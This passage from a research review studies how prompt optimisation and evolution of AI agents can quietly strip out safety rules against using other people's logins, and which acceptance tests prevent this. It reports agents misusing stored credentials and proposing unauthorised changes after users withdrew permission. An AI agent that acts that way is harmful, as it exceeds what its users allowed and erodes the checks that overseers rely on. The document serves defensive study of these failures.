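An approval can also lapse when the language model changes. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied agents whose written instructions contained four overlapping rules against using another person's login details. One rule labelled each stored login with its owner, and another required the agent to compare that login with the user's own. If either rule is enough to prevent misuse, deleting the other causes no visible harm, so a test of the edited instructions doesn't detect the loss.

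In one run, the search accepted three such deletions although it checked for harm in every batch of tasks. The final instructions led to misuse in 2.5% of trials with the model used during the search, but in 57.5% with a weaker model, Qwen3-30B. The table compares several rules for accepting an edit, with six runs per rule.

| An edit must | Runs that became unsafe with the original model | Misuse with the weaker model |
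|---|---|---|
| Solve more tasks | 5 of 6 | 48% |
| Solve more tasks and do little harm in 120 trials | 0 of 6 | 21% |
| Solve more tasks and stay safe if any one remaining rule fails | 0 of 6 | 4% |
| Solve more tasks by a statistically significant margin | 0 of 6 | 0.4% |

The significance test did best here because deleting a rule brought no real benefit, so most deletions that looked helpful were due to luck. It protected much less well in a second environment, where following the safety rules used up steps the agent needed for its task. When a key rule lowered task success by 15 percentage points, a test on 20 tasks kept all six runs safe, but a test on 40 tasks let all six become unsafe because it was better at detecting the real improvement in score from deleting the rule.

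So and colleagues also prevented the search from editing the safety rules, which reduced misuse with the weaker model to 1.9%. However, this protects only text that someone has identified as important. In another experiment, a standard prompt optimiser kept every rule word for word but rewrote the template for the agent's notes, and the new template instructed the agent to log in with the stored details. Two of the optimiser's three final versions led to misuse with the weaker model.

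Most of the runs deliberately deleted one rule per generation, so they don't show how often ordinary searches remove safeguards. The large effects also came from weak models that could solve only about 5% of the ordinary tasks. With two stronger models, the difference in misuse between instructions chosen with and without the significance test was only 2.5 percentage points. Repeating the safety tests after any change of model, as So and colleagues recommend, would reveal the loss before the agent went back into use.

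### Noticing that something has changed

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, each new rule came with documentation and matching tests, and every method received them at once. In practice, an engineer may get no notice when a supplier changes a service, and unauthorised actions can continue until someone discovers the change and writes a test for it. Zhang and colleagues suggest recording which rules each test covered and re-testing programs when a relevant dependency changes, but this works only for dependencies that someone has listed.

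All the main experiments concerned authorisation, where a written rule determines whether each action is allowed and a program can record every violation. They therefore don't cover side effects that no such rule forbids, such as damage to the vase in Lehman's office. The results also don't cover agents that change their own editor or tests, because the team kept the editing models fixed and assumed that the tests judged each action correctly.

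The results also do not show that evolution generally makes agents worse at respecting authorisation. In another experiment, the team evolved how agents handled their conversation history in simulated airline and retail services. It then tested what the agents proposed to do next in conversations where a user had withdrawn permission. The agents proposed an unauthorised change in 63 of 672 cases before evolution and 57 of 672 after six generations, a difference too small to indicate a real change.
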